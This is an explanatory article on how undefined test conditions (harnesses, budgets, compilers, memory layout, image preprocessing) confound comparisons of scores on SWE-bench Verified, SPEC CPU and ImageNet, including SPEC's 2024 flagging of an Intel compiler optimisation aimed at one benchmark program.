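# Why AI benchmark scores are hard to compare when the test conditions are left undefined

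## What goes into a benchmark score besides the model

A computing benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare processors, programs or AI models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of the most common kind of machine learning benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and testing portions, a measure of performance, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose one, and researchers use them to judge progress.

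Those four parts leave out the computer, the wording of the instructions, and the time and money a model may use. Someone has to choose all of these to produce a score, and most benchmarks leave at least some of the choices to whoever runs the test. Two published scores on the same benchmark can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

The *subject* is what a benchmark is meant to compare, such as a model, an algorithm or a processor. The *evaluation condition* is everything a tester applies to the subject to obtain a score: tasks, procedure, code, budget, software and hardware. Both terms come from *Evaluatology* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a general theory of evaluation. The *support system* is the part of the condition that the subject runs on: hardware, operating system, libraries and serving software.

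### From a bug report to a percentage

The running example here is SWE-bench Verified, an AI coding test made up of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the AI system under test writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The benchmark's official program then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. If they pass, the issue counts as resolved, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved.

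A language model on its own turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or run a test. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its context (the text the model sees), runs its tools, handles errors and controls when the run stops. Many researchers call it a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a model plus a harness and lists six jobs for the harness, including selecting what the model observes, checking its work and recovering from failures. People also use "harness" for the program that grades the patches. A clearer name for that program is *scoring code*, the software that poses a benchmark's questions and turns the outputs into a score.

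A SWE-bench Verified score depends partly on which tasks are run, even though the benchmark has a fixed list of 500. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI ran only 477 of them when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. A model that resolves 350 issues scores 73.4% out of 477, but 70% out of 500 if the missing 23 count as failures.

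The team must also choose the prompt and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The team must also decide which tools the model gets, such as a file editor, a search function or a command line. In practice, a harness comes with its own prompts and tools, so choosing a harness means choosing those too.

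The *budget* is the limit on the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps, attempts, time or money that the system may use. Allowing more attempts can raise the score. If a model fixes a certain bug half the time, it has an 87.5% chance of fixing it at least once in three independent tries. A score that counts the best of three tries is therefore not directly comparable to one that counts only the first.

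The patch and the tests usually run in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own memory limit. If the limit is tight, a brief spike in memory use can stop a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Because of this risk, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran one set of agent tasks under six resource settings. The model itself often runs elsewhere, on the servers of its developer or another company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one company may accept only shorter texts or store the model's numbers at lower precision.

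A benchmark score depends partly on how the evaluator counts runs that die because a server returned an error. When Epoch AI compared companies that serve models, it scored such runs as failures after up to three retries. For the scores on its own public benchmarking page, it nearly always clears the errors before publishing. Both policies are sensible, but they can produce different scores for the same model. The number of runs also matters, because outputs vary from one run to the next even at temperature zero. The way a provider groups incoming requests into batches is enough to cause this variation.

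Leaderboards leave out much of this information. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of the 134 public SWE-bench Verified entries they could analyse had a single usable model label, and they had to infer the harness from the submission's name. The US standards agency NIST wrote in early 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Many of the individual choices seem to matter little on their own, but Epoch AI worries that their effects add up over the whole evaluation process.

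### The score as a sum

Statisticians have a standard way of writing down a result that depends on two things at once. NIST's handbook page *Multi-factor Analysis of Variance* gives it as an overall mean, plus an effect for each factor, plus an error. For benchmarks it pays to add one more term, the interaction:

score = grand mean + subject effect + condition effect + interaction + random error

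The grand mean is the average score over all the models and conditions in the comparison. The subject effect is how far one model's average across all the conditions is above or below the grand mean. The condition effect is how much a condition raises or lowers every model's score equally; a generous time limit, for example, might add five points to each. Interaction is what remains for a particular pairing of model and condition, and it appears when a change of condition helps one model more than another. Random error is the part of a score that changes when somebody repeats exactly the same test.

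Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write the same dependence as S(m, c, j), the score for model m under harness c with scoring method j. A leaderboard reports S for one choice of c and j, and readers treat it as a fact about m.

### Two papers and a missing half

In this invented example, Paper 1 reports that model A resolves 70% of the issues under condition X, and Paper 2 reports that model B resolves 74% under condition Y. Is B the better model?

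Subtracting one score from the other removes the grand mean. What remains, leaving random error aside for the moment, is

4 points = (subject effect of B − subject effect of A) + (condition effect of Y − condition effect of X)

The equation should also include the interaction terms. These may not cancel in a larger comparison, but with only two models and two conditions, they are equal for the two pairings tested and cancel out. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy it. Filling in hypothetical scores for the two tests that nobody ran, A under Y and B under X, shows how different the possibilities are.

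| What might be true (invented) | A under X, published | A under Y | B under X | B under Y, published | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is slightly easier than X | 70 | 71 | 73 | 74 | B, by 3 points |
| Y is much easier than X | 70 | 80 | 64 | 74 | A, by 6 points |
| Y suits B in particular | 70 | 70 | 66 | 74 | A under X, B under Y |

If Y is slightly easier, the published gap of 4 points could be 3 points from the model and 1 from the test conditions. If Y is much easier, it could be −6 from the model and +10 from the conditions, which would make the model with the lower published score the better one. Both explanations fit the two papers' scores exactly, so readers can't tell from the scores alone which is correct.

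Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changes the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, so the 10-point story is plausible.

This is *confounding*. The model and the test conditions change together, so nobody can attribute the difference in scores to either one. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) glossary describes confounding as a relationship between causes in which "it is not logically possible to separate the contribution" of any one of them. Because the problem is a logical one, it would remain even if both papers were flawless.

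The bottom row of the table shows a different problem, a *rank reversal*, in which two subjects swap places when the condition changes. Model A scores 70 under both conditions, while B scores 66 under X and 74 under Y. Their averages are equal, but A leads by 4 points under X and B leads by 4 under Y. Even with the complete table, which model is better depends on the condition. Liu and colleagues found a reversal between harnesses rather than models in the public SWE-bench record, where a harness that was ahead with one model fell behind with another.

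Many interactions are milder than a rank reversal. B could lead by 1 point under X and by 7 under Y, which changes the size of its lead but not the order. Whether a mild interaction exists can depend on the unit of measurement. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, makes this point about additive and multiplicative scales. Suppose a new harness lifts one model from 50% to 60% and another from 80% to 90%. Both gain 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. But there is one if we measure the relative reduction in failures, which is a fifth for the weaker model and half for the stronger one. A rank reversal doesn't depend on the unit in this way, because converting both scores from successes to failures, or to odds, does not change which model did better.

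### What repeating the test can fix

So far the example has ignored random error, which most people think of first. The international vocabulary of measurement, from the metrology committee JCGM, defines it as the component of error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. Its average is generally assumed to be zero, so highs and lows tend to cancel. The vocabulary defines systematic error, or bias in everyday usage, as the component that stays constant or varies predictably across the repeats, and averaging does not reduce it when it is constant.

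Suppose, again with invented figures, that each team's score has a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. With one run each, a gap of 4 points could be largely due to luck. If each team averages 100 runs, the standard error falls to 0.2 points for each score and about 0.3 for the gap, so luck is no longer a serious explanation. But the gap is still the sum of a subject gap and a condition gap, and 3 + 1 fits it exactly as well as −6 + 10. The narrow error bars may even mislead readers who think they cover every way the comparison could be wrong.

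Adding more tasks runs into a similar wall. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out how dependable a ranking of models becomes as the number of tasks grows without limit. They define reliability as the share of variation in the models' measured standing that reflects lasting differences between the models. On a single benchmark, its ceiling is

reliability = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of harnesses)

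If the interaction between models and harnesses causes as much variation in scores as differences between the models themselves, testing with one harness caps reliability at 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark contains. Testing with four harnesses raises the cap to 0.8.

In the two-paper case, running the missing tests helps. Testing A under Y is enough for a fair comparison under Y, because both scores then include the same condition effect, which cancels out. Testing B under X as well shows whether the result also holds under X. Repeating all four tests then becomes valuable, because with only one run of each, nobody can tell an interaction between model and condition from a lucky run.

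### When a condition is a confounder

An unreported setting confounds a comparison only when it affects the score and also varies with the model being tested. This typically happens when each developer builds a harness for its own model, picks a budget to match and publishes the result, so the setup changes whenever the model does.

A memory limit can affect a comparison between models A and B in three ways. If one laboratory tests A with 4 gigabytes and another tests B with 16, the limit is a confounder, provided that memory affects the score. If one evaluator gives both models 4 gigabytes, the limit is no longer a confounder, but it may still be an *effect modifier*, a condition that changes the size or direction of the gap between the scores. For example, if B tends to run programs that use more memory, a tight limit will hurt B more than A, and the measured gap will be correct for 4 gigabytes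 but possibly wrong for 16. If the evaluator randomly assigns runs to machines with different amounts of memory, the limit varies independently of the model and adds random error, which averages out over repeated runs.

Medical researchers make the same distinction, between confounders and effect modifiers. *Canine atopic dermatitis clinical trials*, a review of how to test drugs for itching in dogs, gives fleas as a possible confounder, if dogs with fleas are more likely both to show symptoms and to receive the drug. Breed may be an effect modifier, if the drug works better in some breeds than in others. A good trial has to remove the distortion that fleas cause, but a vet would want to know about the difference between breeds because it is a fact about the drug.

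Giving every model the same condition therefore removes confounding but not interaction, as Hardy and colleagues point out. The test may also still measure little about the models. Zhang and colleagues describe a data-collection benchmark whose standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 on it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

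How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that will buy either A or B and run it exactly as its developer did can compare 70% with 74% directly, allowing for random error, because it is choosing between whole packages of model and setup. Hardy and colleagues describe a good fit between model and harness as signal for someone choosing a system to deploy, but error for someone ranking the models themselves.

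## From 1989: CPU suites fix the programs and leave much of the machine open

Long before anyone tested language models, computer buyers had to choose between whole packages of parts. In the 1980s, computer makers advertised their machines with figures such as millions of instructions per second, and each could pick the figure that made its own product look best. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, began in 1988 as a non-profit organisation to set common tests. Its founders started from the view that "An ounce of honest data is worth a pound of marketing hype". Its members include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers.

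SPEC published its first suite of processor tests in 1989 and has replaced it several times since. Many of the scores now in circulation come from CPU2017, which has 43 tests. In May, SPEC (2026) released the successor to that suite, CPU2026, which has 52.

### Real programs with checked answers

The tests are mostly real applications. CPU2026 includes the Stockfish chess program, the Python interpreter, a database and a model of regional ocean currents. SPEC supplies them as source code, the text that programmers write, which testers may edit only in a few narrow circumstances. Before running a test, they must put the code through a compiler, which translates it into instructions for a particular processor.

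Small artificial tests are easier to run, but their results can be badly misleading. SPEC gives the example of a benchmark that repeats a loop a billion times and prints nothing. Compilers are allowed to skip work that has no effect on a program's output, so one compiler could look a billion times faster than another because it deleted the loop. A program that hits an error may also finish early, having done half the work. SPEC's tools therefore check the answers as well as the time, and a run with wrong answers doesn't count.

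Supplying source code lets people test chips, operating systems and compilers that did not exist when SPEC assembled the suite. But every score then depends partly on the quality of the compiler.

### From run times to a score

SPEC times every program on a reference machine, which for CPU2026 is an old Lenovo server with an Ampere eMAG processor. Each program's ratio is its time on the reference machine divided by its time on the machine under test. For instance, a program that plays Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 on one tested system, a ratio of 12.7. Testers run everything three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower run.

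The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios. For n programs with ratios r₁ to rₙ, it is

score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

An invented example with three programs shows why SPEC does not use an ordinary average. The table gives run times in seconds for two machines, A and B, and two possible reference machines.

| Program | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
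| Compiler | 400 | 800 | 200 | 100 |
| Chess | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 800 | 400 | 100 | 200 |

With the first reference machine, A's ratios are 2, 4 and 8, and B's are 4, 4 and 4. An ordinary average puts A ahead, by 4.67 to 4. With the second, A's ratios are 4, 4 and 4, while B's are 8, 4 and 2, so the ordinary average now puts B ahead by the same margin, although neither machine has changed. The geometric mean is the cube root of 64, or 4, for both machines in both cases. This works for any set of times, because the reference times cancel when we divide one machine's score by the other's:

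score of A ÷ score of B = ((b₁/a₁) × (b₂/a₂) × … × (bₙ/aₙ))^(1/n)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two machines' times on the first program, and so on. The choice of reference machine therefore cannot distort a comparison. The formula also gives every program the same influence. In a suite of ten, halving the run time of any one program multiplies the score by 2^(1/10), an increase of about 7%.

SPEC reports two kinds of score. *SPECspeed* runs one copy of each program and measures how quickly it finishes. *SPECrate* runs several copies at once and measures how much work the machine completes per unit of time, so SPEC multiplies the ratio of the reference machine's time to the tested machine's time by the number of copies. If the reference machine takes 638 seconds for one copy and the tested machine takes 295 seconds for four, the score is 4 × 638/295, or about 8.65. A chip with many slow cores can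 beat one with a few fast cores on SPECrate and lose to it on SPECspeed.

Each kind of score also comes in two versions that allow different amounts of tuning. Compilers have options, called flags, that control how they optimize a program for speed. For a *base* score, the tester must use the same compiler and flags, in the same order, for all programs within a suite that are written in the same language. For a *peak* score, the tester may choose different flags for each program. The tester may also compile a program, run it on practice data, and compile it again using information from that run about how the program behaves.

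Critics of SPEC's 1992 suite had asked for a similar split, with one set of flags for all programs and a separate contest for experts in which anything was allowed. SPEC (2020) describes base in the CPU2017 run rules as the performance available to someone who cares about speed but does not want to tune each program. Anyone who publishes a peak score on SPEC's website must publish the base score too.

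### What the tester chooses and has to disclose

The rules are strict about the programs but allow a lot of variation in the machine. The table summarises the rules for a base score. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a computer and controls things like its power use.

| Part of the test | What the rules fix | What the tester chooses | What the tester must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Source code, inputs and correct answers | Almost nothing | Any approved flags needed to make a program work |
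| Compiler | Same compiler and flags for all programs in a language | Which compiler and flags | Name, version, all flags and their meaning |
| Copies or threads | Same number for every program | The number | The number |
| Memory | No set amount or layout | Size, type and arrangement | Size, and any other choice that affects speed |
| Operating system | No particular system | System, tuning and background services | Name, version, tuning and relevant services turned off |
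| Firmware | No particular version | Version and settings | Tuning choices and what they mean |

The choices in the third column have limits. Customers must be able to buy every component within three months of publication, and its maker must document and support it. This rules out a compiler that exists only inside the company.

The last column is SPEC's main safeguard. SPEC requires testers to report enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. The rules give the example of an invented company whose standard installation script makes 351 changes to a computer. Seventeen of them affect the score, and nobody at the company remembers four of those. The tester is still responsible for finding and documenting all 17, and decides to install the system from scratch instead.

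A report from April 2023 shows how much detail SPEC publishes with a score. It gives a CPU2017 base score of 282 on the integer SPECrate suite for a server made by xFusion (SPEC, 2023). It also gives the run times for all ten programs and lists the two Intel processors, the 16 memory modules, the firmware version and the compiler flags. It records that the tester compiled the programs on a different computer and cleared the file cache before the run, and it lists the users logged in at the time.

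SPEC assumes that testers are honest and does not send independent auditors. A committee reviews the results submitted for SPEC's website. When a company publishes a score elsewhere, any SPEC member can ask for the raw files, and the company must supply them within ten working days.

Comparisons can still be confounded when the test conditions are disclosed, but readers can then search for two results that differ only in the processor, or buy the listed parts and run the missing test themselves. Readers of the two invented papers could do neither, because they did not know what conditions X and Y were.

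### A score for systems that people use to rank chips

SPEC has never said that SPEC CPU isolates the processor, though a common complaint is that it doesn't. In its product description, SPEC writes that CPU2026 stresses "a system's processor, memory subsystem and compiler", and it explains in the overview that the suites depend on all three intentionally. SPEC also states in the run rules that results are "for systems, not just for chips".

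When a benchmark measures a whole system, the compiler and memory are part of what is measured, so their effects don't need to be separated from the processor's. When readers treat the score as a measure of the processor alone, the compiler and memory become test conditions. They often change when the processor does, which makes the processor's own effect hard to isolate.

People often read the scores this way. AMD and Intel use SPEC CPU as a standard benchmark for their processors, according to heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*. SPEC encourages this reading. When it released CPU2026, its president, David Reiner, recommended the suite to anyone who wanted to understand "the true performance of these CPUs". According to the run rules, chip companies also set target scores when they begin designing a processor, and use such estimates to compare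 their own plans with a competitor's.

There are practical reasons for this. SPEC advises buyers to test their own applications if they can, but admits that this is often impractical. Running the suite is also slow. A full CPU2026 run of the integer SPECrate programs took 18 hours on one 2019 system. Published scores are free and cover many machines.

The ranking is also less arbitrary than the complaint suggests. Every company that publishes a score wants a high one, so it will usually pick fast memory, a good compiler and favourable settings. Comparing two scores then means comparing the best systems two companies could build around their chips. That is a reasonable guide to the chips when the gap between them is much larger than tuning could add. Researchers at BenchCouncil, a benchmarking research organisation, have since measured how much CPU2017 scores move when the open conditions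 change.

The argument is weakest for compilers, because some chip makers write their own. The xFusion server, for example, had Intel processors and ran programs built with Intel's compiler. A company that makes both the chip and the compiler can tune one to the other, much as an AI developer tunes a harness to its own model. Chips and Cheese (2024), a website about chip design, notes that processor makers sometimes optimise for the SPEC suites.

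### How an unused setting can change a result

SPEC's rules require testers to disclose everything relevant to performance, which assumes that they know what is relevant. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) reports large effects from two conditions that hardly anyone would think to disclose.

One was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text that the operating system gives every program when it starts. It holds settings such as the folders to search for other software. The system loads this text into memory before the call stack, where a program keeps its local variables. Making a setting longer therefore changes the address where the stack starts, even if the program never uses that setting. A processor's speed depends partly on how data lines up in memory. On the chip they studied, for instance, alignment affects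 whether reading a value has to wait for an earlier write to finish.

The other condition was link order. Programmers usually split a large program into many files, which a tool called a linker joins after compiling. The order of the files changes where each piece of code sits in memory, but not what the program does. In a simulated processor whose workings the researchers could inspect, a frequently used loop ran faster under link orders that fitted it inside a single line of the cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor.

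To measure the effects, the researchers tested whether the O3 setting of the gcc compiler produces faster programs than the less aggressive O2. They used the 12 C programs from an earlier SPEC suite, CPU2006, and divided the running time under O2 by the time under O3. A result above 1 means O3 helps. For link order, they tried the default order, alphabetical order and 31 random ones. For the environment, they lengthened an unused setting by 63 bytes at a time. They repeated each measurement five times, on machines with almost nothing else running.

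For many programs, the answer depended on the setup. The table shows the results on two Intel processors. Only nine of the programs were tested on the older one, the Pentium 4.

| | Core 2 | Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Link order: programs where O3 helped in some setups and hurt in others | 5 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Link order: median gap between best and worst result for O3 | 2 points | 8 points |
| Environment size: programs where O3 helped in some setups and hurt in others | 4 of 12 | 6 of 9 |
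| Environment size: median gap between best and worst result for O3 | 1 point | 4 points |

The effect of O3 varied much more for some programs than for the median program. On the Core 2, changing only the environment size shifted the effect on lbm, a fluid simulation, from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. Changing only the link order shifted the effect on perlbench, which runs Perl scripts, from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. The researchers expected Intel's own compiler to handle Intel's chips better, but with that compiler the effect of O3 changed sign for 10 of the 12 programs, depending on link order.

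The five repeats agreed closely, so the differences were not due to chance. A careful researcher who used only one setup would have found a precise, reproducible answer that results from another setup would contradict. In metrology terms, the error was systematic. To check the cause, Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address every time. Environment size then had no effect on any program except perlbench, which copies the environment into another part of memory.

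Using more programs did not solve the problem either. When the researchers averaged the speedup over all 12 programs, it still varied by 7% across 66 setups. Agreeing on one link order would also not be enough, because the effect of link order depends on the chip. The best order for perlbench on the Pentium 4 was not the best on the Core 2, so any single order could favour one of the chips.

To correct for this, they deliberately varied the setup, measuring perlbench under all 484 combinations of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, and compared the two distributions of running times. O3 made the program 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 percentage points. That result is much closer to zero than either −7% or +8%, and it is more trustworthy, at least for the two conditions they varied.

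The experiment compared compiler settings on one machine at a time, and the processors are now old, so it does not show that published rankings of chips are wrong. Shifts of a few percent would not reverse a 30% gap between two servers, but they matter much more for the small improvements common in research. Among 88 papers with experimental evaluations from four leading conferences, the median reported speedup was 10%, and none of the papers dealt adequately with this kind of bias.

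### An optimisation for one program

Link order affects a score by accident, but in early 2024 SPEC acted on a case that was harder to attribute to chance. It added a note to thousands of CPU2017 results that testers had obtained with certain versions of Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* counts more than 2,500 affected results, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* counts more than 2,600. Most came from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors.

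The xFusion result is one of them, and its report now includes the full note. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one program, xalancbmk, which converts documents between formats. SPEC cited rule 1.4 of the CPU2017 rules, under which publishing a score amounts to claiming that the methods behind it improve performance for a wider class of programs than the SPEC suites. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but left the old ones in its database "for historical reference". Tom's Hardware described the old results as effectively invalidated.

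The effect on the overall score was probably modest. ServeTheHome compared an affected HPE server with a Dell server that had newer, faster Intel chips and a later compiler without the optimisation. The Dell server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but markedly lower on xalancbmk. From this gap, the site estimated that the optimisation had raised Intel's overall scores by a single-digit percentage. The servers differed in maker, chips and compiler version, so the comparison is confounded. Still, a faster chip falling behind on only the program in question is fairly strong evidence of the optimisation's effect. The estimate also fits the scoring formula, since doubling the speed of xalancbmk would have raised the geometric mean by only about 7%.

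A few percent is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched servers. It would have little effect on a comparison between two Intel servers tested with the same compiler, but it would distort a comparison between an Intel server and a competitor's.

Disclosure helped SPEC work out which results to mark, because each report named the compiler and its version. But it didn't reveal what the compiler did to that one program. Anyone reading the xFusion report in 2023 would have seen only a version number and a list of flags.

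### What changed in 2026

The CPU2026 rules deal with such cases more directly. In the 2017 rules, SPEC conceded that it is sometimes hard to tell a legitimate optimisation that happens to help the benchmark from one that targets it. For CPU2026, SPEC bans "benchmark specials", which it defines as methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code.

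SPEC first applies two tests. A method counts as a special if, for example, it recognises a SPEC program by name or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC program before compilation. SPEC's description of the Intel optimisation seems to match the latter condition. A method is not a special if it speeds up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method to the median of ten without it. When a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC considers a list of more subjective signs, such as whether an open-source compiler project has adopted it.

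The 1.75% threshold looks low next to the results from 2009. On the Core 2, link order alone typically moved the measured benefit of O3 by 2 points, and ten runs with one link order would not have averaged that away. If modern processors are as sensitive, a useless optimisation could pass the test because it happened to shift the code to a better place in memory. A company can also try many programs and present the one that gains. SPEC has some protection against this, because it can inspect the code and a method that also fails the first test goes to the subjective review.

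Testers must now also state whether their compiler comes from a vendor or an open-source community. This may help readers compare chips, because two results that used the same community compiler are easier to compare than two that each used the chip maker's own.

SPEC planned to stop accepting CPU2017 results six months after announcing the new suite, which was in early November 2026. It offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones. Machines that did well on CPU2017 will often do well on CPU2026, but SPEC expects the correlation to be far from perfect because the two suites differ. To compare a server that has only a CPU2017 score with one that has only a CPU2026 score, someone has to run the other suite on one of them.

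## From 2009: ImageNet fixes the photographs and leaves training and testing open

SPEC fixes the programs and requires testers to describe the machine. ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, fixes a set of photographs and the correct answers. To enter its yearly contest, a team only had to upload a text file of guesses.

ImageNet began in 2009 as a collection of labelled photographs, which grew to more than 14 million. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a contest on part of the collection, and the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. The contest made whole entries comparable, but not architectures on their own, because each team also chose how to train its network and how to prepare the test photographs. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026),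 goes further and credits the shared data with "making architectures directly, objectively comparable".

### The rules of the contest

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. From 2012, teams had 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (checking and tuning a system during development) and 100,000 for the final test. The photographs fell into 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. Paid online workers voted on the labels, and the organisers found five mistakes when they checked 1,500 test photographs by hand.

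Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which one the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph. *Top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong:

top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of photographs, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i is right and 1 if it is wrong. *Top-1 error* counts only the first guess. Both measures ranked the contest entries in the same order, so the organisers used only top-5 from 2012. Later papers often use top-1 accuracy instead, because modern networks all score so well on top-5 that it barely separates them.

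The organisers kept the test labels secret for every year except the first. Teams submitted their predictions and a server scored them. Between contests researchers could keep using the server, but only twice a week, so that they could not tune their systems to the test. The organisers had also considered collecting everyone's software and running it themselves, which would have put every entry on the same machines, but they rejected this as infeasible with so many photographs.

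The teams chose everything else, including the training method, the software, the computer, the size of the photographs and the number of networks to combine. In 2014, the organisers set up separate tracks for entries with and without outside training data. Proponents of evaluatology later criticised ImageNet for having no formal evaluation condition.

### From a JPEG file to five guesses

Suppose one of the test photographs is a strawberry, in a JPEG file 500 pixels wide and 400 high.

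The software first *decodes* the file, rebuilding the colour of every pixel from compressed data. The formula is the same everywhere, but some programs use a faster approximation, so the same file can give slightly different colours in different programs.

The next step is *resizing*, commonly by shrinking the shorter side to 256 pixels, which makes this photograph 320 by 256. To colour each new pixel, the software can copy the nearest old pixel or take a weighted average of the four around it, which is the *bilinear* method. According to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), the official example code for PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, defaults to bilinear resizing with the image library Pillow. Even programs that offer the same method can produce different results. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures in machine learning by Liao, Taori and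 colleagues, reports that only one of four common libraries could shrink a picture of a circle without adding visible artefacts.

The software then *crops* the picture, usually to the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. This keeps about 61% of this photograph, so a strawberry at the far left would be cut off before the picture reached the network. The crop's side is usually 224/256, or 0.875, of the resized picture's shorter side, but *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) notes that not every paper follows this ratio.

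The network turns the pixels into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. It normally calculates with 32-bit numbers, but some hardware supports only 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, which are less precise.

A team can run the network once on each picture and take the five highest scores, or run it on several crops of the picture and average the results first. Some well-known papers used ten crops: the centre, the four corners, and a mirror image of each. Teams can also average over several picture sizes or several networks.

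Averaging several networks lowered the error a lot. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu whose best single network had a top-5 error of 5.40%, while an average of six networks had an error of 4.58%. In the paper's figures for two rivals, Microsoft's single network beat Google's, by 5.71% to 5.82%, but Google's combined entry beat Microsoft's, by 4.82% to 4.94%. Gaps this small could be luck. Still, papers of the time sometimes compared single networks with combinations. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) lists an error of 18.2% for one network alongside 16.7% for a combination of six and 13.2% for a combination of seven.

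### Why a bigger test picture can help

The size of the test picture also matters because objects tend to look larger in training than in testing, as Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019). During training, standard software cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of its area, and scales it to 224 by 224 pixels. This gives the network more variety to learn from, but it also enlarges the objects. At test time the software uses most of the photograph, and Touvron and colleagues calculated that the same object then appears, on average, at about 80% of its size in training.

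Enlarging the test picture by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, should make up for this. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means testing at 280 pixels. They tested one trained copy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that researchers still use as a baseline, at eight sizes.

| Test size in pixels | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 65.4 |
| 224 (usual setting) | 77.0 |
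| 256 | 78.0 |
| 288 | 78.4 |
| 320 | 78.3 |
| 384 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 76.6 |

The best size was 288 pixels, close to the predicted 280. The network gained 1.4 percentage points over the usual setting without any further training. When the researchers also retrained its last layers for larger pictures, it reached 79.8% at 320 pixels. Some of the gain comes from extra computation, since a 288-pixel square has 65% more pixels to process than a 224-pixel one. Even so, two papers could correctly report 77.0% and 78.4% for the same network.

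### What decoding and resizing can cost

*SysNoise* (2023) measures the effect of the smaller steps. The researchers trained more than 20 networks with one fixed procedure, then changed a single step at test time. They tried four image decoders and 11 ways of resizing. They also converted the pictures to another colour format and back, as some chips do, and lowered the numerical precision.

The table shows results for four of the networks. MCUNet is small enough to run on a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

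| Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Points lost: decoder, average | Points lost: resizing, average (worst) | Points lost: colour format | Points lost: 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 79.97 | 0.57 | 1.13 (2.31) | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.32 | 0.18 | 0.42 (1.76) | 1.21 | 0.76 |

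Most of the losses are about a point or less, but they differ between networks. Changing the colour format lowers Swin-Tiny's score by 1.21 points and hardly affects EfficientNet-B2. This change alone cuts Swin-Tiny's lead from 1.35 points to 0.19.

The changes can also add up. Together they lower ResNet-50's score by 3.95 points, which puts it below what the smaller ResNet-34 scores under normal conditions. The same changes lower ResNet-34's score by 4.25 points, so ResNet-50 is still ahead when both networks are tested under the same conditions.

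Scores can fall when a network is tested with different image-processing code from the code used to train it. A ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.6% with that method and 72.1% with the nearest-pixel method of another library, OpenCV. One trained with OpenCV's nearest-pixel method scored 76.1% with it and 74.8% with Pillow's bilinear. A laboratory that uses the same code throughout avoids this loss, but an outsider who downloads a trained network and tests it with different code risks it. The size of the loss depends on the change. Switching the image decoder from Pillow to OpenCV made practically no difference, while switching to a third program, FFmpeg, lowered the score by 1.1 points.

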